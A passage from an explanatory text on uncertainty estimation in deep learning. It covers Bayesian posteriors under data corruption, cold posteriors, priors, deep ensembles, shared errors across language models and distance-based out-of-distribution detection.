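### Near-exact averaging on clean and corrupted photographs

When an approximation uses little computation, it is hard to know whether a bad result comes from the posterior or from the approximation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, therefore ran HMC on real networks without trying to limit the computation. They used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they made three separate runs, discarded the first 50 positions of each and kept the next 240, which gave them 720 networks to average. Each position took 70,248 steps. The total computation equaled 60 million passes over the training set in ordinary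 training. They don't propose it as a practical method.

The three runs gave similar predictions for most test images but did not fully agree on the weights, so even this sample is imperfect. A single run also passed through what looked like several separate peaks. A Gaussian around one peak, as in the Laplace approximation or ordinary variational inference, would miss most of the region that run explored.

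On clean data, HMC had the highest accuracy and the best log-likelihood (the negative of cross-entropy) on two collections of photographs and one of film reviews, ahead of both single networks and ensembles of many separately trained networks. Its calibration was about as good as that of the other averaging methods and better than that of a single network.

The ranking reversed when Izmailov and colleagues damaged the CIFAR-10 test photographs in 16 ways, at five levels of severity. HMC became the worst of the methods they compared, and at high severity a single ordinary network did better. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the HMC average was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%, although HMC had been more than 5 points ahead on clean ones. Its log-likelihood also got worse, so the problem wasn't just justified uncertainty about images it could no longer recognise.

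People often recommend Bayesian methods for exactly these situations, so the result needed an explanation.

### Weights that the data never tested

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that make no difference on the training data. Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the border are black, with a value of zero, in every image. Each unit in the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A pixel that is always zero contributes nothing, so every value of its weight has the same likelihood, just as the two networks fitted the sofa photographs equally well. The posterior for this weight is therefore the same as the prior, and HMC gives it a random value in each sample. Ordinary training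 with weight decay pushes the weight to zero, because shrinking it doesn't worsen the fit to the training data.

The random weights are harmless while the border stays black. Suppose fog raises 64 border pixels from 0 to 0.5, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.5. These pixels then add to each first-layer unit a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.5 × √64 = 2, whereas they add nothing in the ordinary network.

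The random amounts cancel out when the samples of a linear model are averaged, but they don't always cancel in a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Suppose a unit's sum should be −1, so its output should be 0. If one sample adds 2 to the sum and another subtracts 2, the outputs are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. This error then passes to the next layer.

The same argument applies to any fixed relation between pixels, so it can apply to CIFAR-10 photographs even though their borders aren't always black. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights stays as random as it was under the prior. Noise that changes the two pixels from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 then shifts the unit's weighted sum by 0.1 times that random difference. In a convolutional network, the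 relations that matter are those within each small patch that a filter covers.

This account also predicts that noise should reduce the Bayesian average's accuracy more than rotating or shifting an image, because noise breaks the relations between pixels, while rotation and shifting mostly preserve them. In tests on small networks, the Bayesian average did worst on noise and best on rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared digits. Izmailov and colleagues also added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network's. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

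On MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than chance, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. But on photographs from another collection that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average beat a single ordinary network, though not the ensemble.

Methods that need less compute can avoid the problem because they approximate the posterior less closely. Ensemble members and the thinned copies in Monte Carlo dropout all come from ordinary training, which has already pushed the untested weights towards zero.

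The researchers then changed the prior for the first layer. Their new prior, which uses the training images but not their labels, gives the weights little variance along directions in which the images hardly vary, so an untested weight starts close to zero and stays there. Accuracy under shift improved on most tests, especially those with noise, and the Bayesian network became competitive with an ensemble. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior alone helped little, but another, which constrains the sum of the weights, helped substantially. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than ordinary training. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which others had recommended, did not solve the problem either.

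### Cold posteriors

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had already reported that the standard posterior predicted worse than ordinary training even on familiar data, and that artificially sharpening it solved the problem. They sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and rescaling it. T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and a lower T gives a cold posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weight settings. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling acts on the logits.

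Cooling to T = 1/100 has the same effect as counting every observation 100 times, apart from its effect on the prior. For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, with a uniform prior, it produces the posterior for 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. The standard deviation falls from 13 percentage points to 1.4 without any new tosses.

For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy both improved once the temperature T fell below 1/10, and the gain lasted down to 1/10,000. For film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 1/100 and 1/5. If predictions are best when the posterior is computed as if there were ten or a thousand times more data, its spread is hard to take literally as a measure of how much evidence the network has. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use better approximations would be if the true posterior predicts badly.

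Izmailov and colleagues answered with their HMC results, in which the uncooled posterior did better than ordinary training on the same two tasks. They attributed the benefit of cooling to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. When they turned augmentation off in the original code, the benefit on CIFAR-10 disappeared. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) describes a later analysis, which showed that naive augmentation makes the calculation undercount the training data, so cooling restores some of the missing weight. But another group handled augmentation in a more principled way and still found that cooling helped.

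Clean labels may partly explain why cooling helps. Suppose a photograph enters a data set only if three people independently call it a cat. Its label then carries the evidence of three labels, so counting it three times is correct. Standard data sets contain few labelling errors, but a Bayesian network with the usual prior may treat the labels as noisy and fit them too loosely. Marek and colleagues found that without cooling, a ResNet's confidence on its training photographs stayed low whatever the width of the Gaussian prior, while with cooling it could reach 99%. They then designed a prior that favours weights that give confident predictions on the training images, and without cooling it almost matched the cold posterior.

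Their result suggests that cooling works partly by correcting an assumption about aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels. But the correction is crude, because cooling also narrows the range of networks in the average, and that range represents epistemic uncertainty.

A poor approximation to the posterior can create the same effect even when the prior and the likelihood are exactly right. In the linear example, mean-field inference gave a variance of 0.039 on the familiar input instead of 0.020. A temperature of about one half corrects this, but it also lowers the variance on the unfamiliar input to 0.020, where the exact value is 2.00. Matching that value would require a temperature of 51. Odgers and colleagues observe the same conflict in their experiments, where cooling brings the predictions closer to the exact posterior on familiar data and warming does so on unfamiliar data.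 An engineer who chooses the temperature using familiar examples may therefore make the network more overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximations on three small image datasets, each with four families of priors and a wide range of temperatures. The results depended heavily on the approximation and little on the family of prior. Cooling helped mean-field methods a great deal, but they were still the least accurate even at their best temperature. Cooling gave mixed results for the Laplace approximation and mattered less for methods that train several networks and push them to differ. The experiments used no data augmentation, so augmentation can't explain the benefit of cooling here.

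The effect seems to have several causes, and a cold posterior that predicts well is not by itself an argument against Bayesian averaging. But the temperature is one more setting to tune, and tuning it for accuracy, as Cheng and colleagues did with their other training settings, does not guarantee a sensible measure of uncertainty.

### Whether the prior is at fault

Defenders of Bayesian averaging reply that bad assumptions cause these failures, not the averaging. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) argue that Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability, so a useless posterior points to a bad prior or a bad likelihood. The border pixels are evidence for this view, because the standard Gaussian prior assumes that a pixel in the corner is as likely to matter as one in the middle of a digit, which few people would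 say in advance.

People have opinions about functions, for example that similar inputs should usually get similar outputs, but nobody has useful opinions about individual weights. A Gaussian prior on the weights also implies a prior on functions, which can be strange. Tran and colleagues drew networks at random from such a prior and found that each one assigned nearly all MNIST digits to a single class. In deep networks with another common design, the random functions tended towards flat lines.

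They replaced this with a prior based on a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, given how close the inputs are. Before looking at any labels, they tuned the prior on the weights until random networks behaved like random functions from the Gaussian process. They then sampled from the posterior with a stochastic-gradient version of HMC. These are their results for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, without augmentation:

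| Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian prior | 85.3% | 0.498 |
| Fixed Gaussian prior, cooled | 87.7% | 0.396 |
| Gaussian prior tuned to the Gaussian process | 86.9% | 0.429 |
| Flexible prior with adjustable widths | 87.3% | 0.409 |
| Flexible prior tuned to the Gaussian process | 88.2% | 0.381 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 87.8% | 0.393 |

The best of these priors did better than cooling, so here changing the prior could replace the artificial sharpening. About two thirds of the gain in accuracy over the fixed Gaussian came from making the prior flexible, and the rest came from matching it to the Gaussian process. On corrupted photographs, the same prior beat the ensemble in both accuracy and cross-entropy at every level of severity.

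That is the best evidence for the defence, because nobody designed this prior with corrupted pixels in mind. But in the experiments on 512 TPUs, a stochastic-gradient sampler was consistently more robust to corruption than full HMC, even with an ordinary prior, so some of the robustness that Tran and colleagues found may come from their sampler. Their ensemble also had only five members.

The defence is logically correct but less useful in practice. One can blame the prior for any failure afterwards, but a hospital has to choose the prior before knowing how next year's scans will differ. The prior that fixed most of the border-pixel problem came from researchers who had already seen the failure. Cheng and colleagues found that priors made little difference, but this does not refute the defence, because they tested only simple priors on individual weights and say that priors over functions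 might behave differently. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that cooling also helps agents that learn simplified video games by trial and error, and it attributes the problem to poorly chosen assumptions.

### Function priors for networks already in use

Full HMC is impractical for large models, so recent work seeks sensible behaviour far from the data without sampling all the weights. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, calls it virtually impossible to formulate a good prior on weights that nobody can interpret. The library therefore lets users put a Gaussian process prior on the function the network computes. This suits scientific problems, where a researcher may know in advance, for example, that a quantity repeats every year. Such prior knowledge is harder to state for a function that maps photographs to diagnoses.

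Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs. The prior widens for inputs far from the training data so that uncertainty rises there. To train the method without examples of real shifts, they draw small random samples from the training set and treat the differences between them as simulated shifts. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on both artificial and real data. However, small samples of one hospital's data may differ from each other much less than data from two hospitals would.

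*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty without changing the trained network. It uses SmolVLA, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model and controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. For each situation, SmolVLA computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what it has processed. The method stores the embeddings of the training demonstrations and computes how uncertain a Gaussian process would be about a new embedding.

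With a single stored embedding, the kernel gives its similarity to the new embedding as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in units of a chosen length. Apart from a small correction for noise, the remaining variance is 1 minus the square of that similarity. It is 0 at the stored embedding, 0.22 at half a unit, 0.63 at one unit and 0.98 at two. With many stored embeddings, each one lowers the variance nearby. The calculation doesn't use the robot's actions. New demonstrations reduce the uncertainty about similar situations as soon as the engineers add them.

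This approach avoids HMC's failure on corrupted photographs because it doesn't average actions and so can't make them worse. But it measures distance only between the network's embeddings, so if training has made the embeddings of a familiar and an unfamiliar object nearly identical, the variance will be low for both. A Gaussian on the last layer of a classifier has the same weakness.

Across simulated household tasks, the variance correlated with failure rate about as strongly as the disagreement between two separately trained policies did (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75). The two measures were also about equally useful for choosing which situations to hand to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. Scoring a situation with the variance took up to about 50 times less computing time.

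However, simply counting how many demonstrations of each task the robot had trained on did at least as well on both tests. Keller and colleagues found that this count had a rank correlation of 0.82. The standard tests therefore mostly measure whether a method can recognise a task the robot has not trained on. That is still useful when a new task has no label, because its demonstrations can't then be counted. Within a single task, where the standard starting positions differ little, neither approach was much better than chance at choosing what to hand over. Both improved when the researchers made larger changes, such as rewording the instructions or blacking out a camera.

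Some changes raised the uncertainty without lowering the robot's success rate. For example, mild noise in the camera images made the wrist camera's input look unfamiliar. Other changes, which the method detected almost perfectly, had effects ranging from a slightly lower success rate to complete failure. Even a good measure of how little the training data cover a situation therefore cannot replace an estimate of how likely the model is to fail.

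## Training several networks and comparing their answers

Bayesian methods define a distribution over weights and then approximate it with a manageable amount of computation. A deep ensemble is simpler. An engineer trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the predicted probabilities. Ensembles have usually beaten the less computationally demanding Bayesian approximations on corrupted photographs, but researchers disagree about why, and the benefit shrinks when the networks share most of their training.

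### The procedure and its cost

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. For a classifier it works like this:

1. Choose a proper loss, such as cross-entropy.
2. Give each of M copies of the network different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
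3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Run every copy on the new input and take the plain average of their probabilities.

The original method also has an optional training step. For each example, the program computes a tiny change to the input that would raise the loss, and trains the network on the changed copy too. This improved single networks, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

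Older ensemble methods often trained each model on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse, because the usual resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and deep networks do better with more data. Random starting weights and random ordering of the data already made the networks different enough.

Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much memory to store. The training runs don't depend on each other, so a company with enough chips can do them all at once. On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, two together had 20.5%, five had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first few.

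An ensemble weights its networks equally, so it isn't quite a small sample from the posterior. In the example with cats on sofas, the face network had 99.6% of the posterior probability after 100 photographs, but an ensemble containing one network of each kind would still weight them 50–50. Equal weighting is a disadvantage if one of the networks is right, but it can help if none of them is, because an average of several wrong models may be better than any one of them.

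### Why separate training runs might disagree

The training loss constrains a network's outputs only on the training examples. If different random initial weights lead the networks to different outputs elsewhere, the networks should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on examples in which the two inputs are always equal, shows how this can happen. Suppose the data require the weights to add up to 1 but, as before, do not determine their difference. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference keeps its random starting value. A run that starts with weights of 0.9 and −0.3 ends at 1.1 and −0.1, while one that starts at −0.5 and 0.5 ends at 0 and 1. Both models predict 1 for the familiar input (1, 1), but for the unfamiliar input (1, −1) the first predicts 1.2 and the second predicts −1.

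With weight decay, the disagreement disappears. Both runs end with weights close to 0.5 and 0.5, and both predict about 0 for the unfamiliar input, although the training data don't determine the correct answer. Something similar can happen in deep networks whenever the architecture or training procedure favours one solution, so random starts don't guarantee disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. If backgrounds are easier to learn than faces, for example, all five networks may use the background and confidently label a cat on a lawn "dog".

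In early tests, the networks did disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which remained highly confident about some letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

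*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) established the reputation of ensembles. It compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, with and without temperature scaling, and with Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference. It also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they are applied only to the last layer. The data included handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, newsgroup posts, online advertisements and bacterial DNA.

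Each set of test photographs had 80 corrupted versions, made by applying 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. The table gives the upper quartile of the ECE, the value that a quarter of the shifted test sets exceeded. The advertising data had a different kind of shift, described below.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
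| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

On photographs, the ensemble's lead in calibration came mostly from the harder corruptions. At the lower quartile on ImageNet, dropout had a smaller expected calibration error (ECE) than the ensemble, 0.017 compared with 0.022. Ensembles were also the most accurate method on corrupted photographs. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

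For the text test, the classifier was trained on posts from ten newsgroups and then tested on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble's predictions had consistently higher entropy on the new groups. On shifted handwritten digits, variational inference did best rather than the ensemble, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet or on the text network, so success on digits was a poor predictor of success on the other datasets.

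Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. On the advertising data, where the task is to predict whether a user will click, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categories with random ones. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the categories were random. The ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's.

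In the DNA test, the networks learned ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 unknown ones. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. Every answer about an unknown class counts as wrong, so this figure depends partly on how many sequences from unknown classes the test contained. It is still a bad result for anyone who planned to accept answers above 90% confidence without checking them.

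### Whether disagreement adds information

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested the usual explanation for these results, that the networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and found little support for it.

They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. It is 0 if one class has all the probability, and 0.5 if two classes have half each. For an ensemble, it splits exactly into two parts, much as entropy does:

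ensemble uncertainty = variance between the networks + average uncertainty of a single network

The variance here is summed over the classes. The two tumour networks that give 99% and 1% have an average of 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Each network alone has an uncertainty of 0.02, and the remaining 0.48 is variance. If both networks had given 50%, the total would also be 0.5, but none of it would be variance.

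If disagreement between networks measures unfamiliarity, shifted photographs should produce more variance than familiar ones even when single networks are equally uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Variance was higher on shifted photographs overall, as earlier work had found, but at any given level of single-network uncertainty it was nearly the same for shifted and familiar photographs. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

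A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the variance is 0.10 on photographs that are hard for a single network and 0.01 on easy ones, in both the familiar and shifted sets. If 10% of the familiar photographs are hard, their average variance is 0.019. If 40% of the shifted photographs are hard, their average is 0.046. Disagreement more than doubles only because more of the photographs are hard, which a single network's confidence would also have shown.

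Abe and colleagues also found that a larger network can match an ensemble's gains. The Brier score connects this to the variance:

average Brier score of the networks − Brier score of the ensemble = variance

(The paper prints the left side with its sign reversed.) The variance on a photograph is therefore exactly how much averaging improves the score there. An ensemble of four ResNets and one wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved over the average small network on mostly the same photographs, with correlations of 0.81 on the original set and 0.76 on the newer one.

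The pattern held across many more networks. A single network's accuracy on familiar photographs predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite closely. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when they combined different architectures, so their advantage on shifted photographs comes from being more accurate in general.

Abe and colleagues made a different comparison from Ovadia and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict theirs. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters per layer and found no improvement under medium or severe corruption. That change only roughly quadruples the number of weights, whereas their ensemble had ten times as many as the original network. Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that already matched the ensemble on familiar data. They acknowledge that finding such a network isn't always easy, while anyone can train the same one again.

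Their variance test compared familiar photographs with shifted ones from classes the networks knew, so it doesn't cover unknown classes, such as a lorry shown to a pet classifier. It also didn't check whether the networks disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones, so disagreement might still help to find errors among answers with the same confidence. The failure may also be specific to ensembles. In a model simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, Abe and colleagues found that the posterior variance rose on unfamiliar inputs after they controlled for noise. They conclude that the networks in an ensemble are not a faithful sample from the posterior. On this evidence, the variance of an image ensemble shouldn't be read as a separate measurement of epistemic uncertainty.

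### Averaging lowers confidence

A simpler explanation for much of the good calibration in the 2019 comparison is that averaging makes predictions less confident. Suppose five networks give a photograph of a cat on a lawn these probabilities of "cat": 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%. Three of them choose "cat" and two choose "dog", and their confidences in their own answers average 88%. The averaged prediction is only 60% "cat". An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average of its networks' confidences, and equals it when they all choose the same class.

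Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence, and it usually raises accuracy too, because the networks' separate mistakes partly cancel. If the networks are overconfident, both changes close the gap between confidence and accuracy. If they are already calibrated, the ensemble becomes underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured this on CIFAR-100:

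| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| One network after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 |

Calibrating the networks before averaging their predictions produced the worst-calibrated ensemble in the table. If that ensemble was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 65%, well below its accuracy. Averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the result fixes this. The best temperature was below 1 in every experiment, so the correction raised confidence.

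Averaging affects networks that start out underconfident even more. A common cause of underconfidence is mixup, a training technique that blends two photographs and their labels. In a test with noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained with mixup on only 1,000 images had an average ECE of 0.066. Averaging them raised accuracy from 59% to 65% but also raised the ECE to 0.151, and correcting the average lowered it to 0.017. Several of the newest image classifiers are individually underconfident, so an uncorrected ensemble of them would probably be worse calibrated than its members.

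Rahaman and Thiery suspect the same mechanism contributes to the cold posterior effect, because sharpening a posterior counteracts the confidence lost through averaging. Their correction worked on this one kind of noise, but like any temperature fitted to familiar data, it may fail on other shifts.

### Shifts from real applications

Blurring photographs may not reproduce the problems a network meets in use. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used data from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications. The networks had to recognise 182 animal species in pictures from cameras at new locations, classify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, and identify genetic treatments from images of cells in new laboratory batches. Two text tasks involved toxic comments and product reviews, and a sixth task was to estimate wealth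 from satellite images. For classification, the paper reported a signed version of the ECE, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

On the image classification tasks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single networks, even though all the networks in an ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and only their last layers were randomly initialized separately. But ensembles tended to become underconfident where the single networks were already well calibrated. For example, on the animal pictures, the Laplace approximation gave the best-calibrated single networks, and combining them produced the most underconfident ensemble.

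Ensembling brought almost no benefit on the text tasks. For these, the researchers fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, by continuing its training on the new task. They suspect that the copies started so close together that they all reached the same solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks also shared a starting point and trained for a similar number of steps (97,000 for the animal pictures, compared with 84,000 for the toxic comments). Both text tasks used the same architecture, so the failure may be specific to that architecture.

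Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method with the near-exact HMC samples for CIFAR-10. On corrupted photographs, even a single network with Monte Carlo dropout made predictions closer to HMC's than an ensemble did. This supports the view that an ensemble approximates the posterior poorly, but HMC did badly on those photographs, so differing from it probably helped the ensemble there.

### Ensembles of language models

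Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large language model five times. Pretraining once and making several copies late in training is much cheaper, but the copies share most of what they have learned, including the mistakes.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a model's reducible loss shows up as disagreement between models. Reducible loss is the part of a model's cross-entropy that a perfect predictor of the next token would avoid. Averaging several models removes some of this loss, and their disagreement reveals only the part removed. Suppose several models each have a loss of 1.00, their ensemble has a loss of 0.95, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.70. Disagreement then reveals 0.05 of each model's 0.30 reducible loss, and the other 0.25 is error the models share.

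One study compared 72 sets of public models of similar size, along with small models trained for the study. In the fitted families, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 17% to 37% and shared error by an estimated 32% to 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but disagreement makes up a growing share of their avoidable error. The estimates of shared error depend on the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows exactly.

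Among the larger public models, disagreement also identified passages with high reducible loss better than a single model's entropy did. This result is more encouraging than those for image classifiers. But the researchers estimated the reducible loss on each passage by comparing the models with a reference model, so the estimate would miss any errors that the reference shares.

In experiments with small models, shared training removed much of the disagreement. Copies of a partly trained model disagreed less the later in training they separated. The fitted trend implies that copies separating halfway through training would lose about 63% of the disagreement between independent models, and that copies separating with a tenth of training left would lose about 82%. Pairs made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, disagreed only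 a quarter to half as much as pairs in which all the weights continued training from the same point. Together with the fitted trend, this implies that the LoRA pairs kept only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

Rewarding the models for disagreeing made them disagree more, but mainly by making each model worse, which cancelled most of the benefit of averaging.

One larger model usually had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total number of weights or the same training computation. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the fitted trends imply that ensembles would eventually have the lower loss. Some ensembles already did better on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

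### Models from different companies

A user can ask several existing models the same question instead of pretraining new ones. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different developer. They wanted to catch the errors that semantic entropy misses because a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

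The score adds the variation among one model's answers to the extra difference between its answers and those of the other models. Two answers from each of the five models worked better than ten from one model. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts and by 0.13 on translation. Among the answers that a model repeated most consistently, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. For GPT-4o on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

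The method works best when a question has one correct answer, since two good summaries can differ without either being wrong. The gains were also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but the gains would also be small if the models had learned the same misconceptions from similar text.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different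 companies. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to people. But whatever the cause, shared mistakes make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. The vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Counting weak models equally with strong ones probably hurt the vote as well.

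How often two models share an error depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how closely their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20% and ρ is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead brings it down to 6.8%.

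Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, using linear probes to read each model's verdict from its hidden state. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models is therefore likely to help more than choosing models from different families.

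They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, one can ask both models whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, and separately whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both say that sixty-one is larger and deny that it is smaller, their answers are wrong but consistent, so the check misses the error.

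## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Comparing the predictions of several networks reveals some errors, but networks trained on the same photographs may all classify a lorry as a cat. To catch such cases, a system needs some measure of how unusual the input itself is. Researchers have built detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and also use OOD detection to test Bayesian networks and ensembles. They now disagree about whether it is a good test, partly because OOD detection is easy to confuse with two other tasks.

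### Three tasks that need different signals

A system might need to detect inputs that come from a different source than its training data, stay calibrated when inputs change, or predict which of its own answers are wrong. Suppose a network estimates the chance that a scan shows a tumour. The table compares three groups of scans. The last column gives the squared gap between the network's estimate and the true chance, which is the part of the expected Brier score that a perfect model would avoid.

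| Scans | Number per 1,000 training scans | True chance | Network's estimate | Expected Brier score | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an old scanner | 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Showing a common cyst | 200 | 10% | 40% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Showing a blurred shadow | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The old scanner's images are easy but unusual, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag them. Cysts are ordinary, but the network misjudges them, so a search for the network's mistaken beliefs should flag them. The network assigns the correct probabilities to blurred shadows, but any answer it gives there will be wrong half of the time, so a predictor of errors should rank them highest.

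In real networks, too, a method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the closest approximation to the true posterior, was better than an ensemble at detecting foreign images, although it was the worst method at classifying damaged ones.

### Measuring distance in a network's features

The simplest detector is the confidence score, on the assumption that foreign inputs get less of it. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, however, so it ignores anything about an image that doesn't help to choose between the classes. Distance-based detectors look at the features instead, which are the values that enter the network's last layer. Lee and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2018, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

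1. Run the training images through the finished classifier and record their features.
2. Compute the average features of each class, and how much the features vary around those averages.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its features to each class average, in units of that variation.
4. Use the shortest of these distances as the score.

If the features vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of (gap ÷ standard deviation)² over all features. The general formula also corrects for correlations between features.

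Suppose a pet classifier has two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Cats average −3 on the first and dogs average 3, while both average 0 on the second. The last layer uses only the first feature, so it gives a lorry at (3, 8) the same confidence as a typical dog at (3, 0). But the lorry is 8 standard deviations from the dog average, so a detector that measures distance from the class averages flags it.

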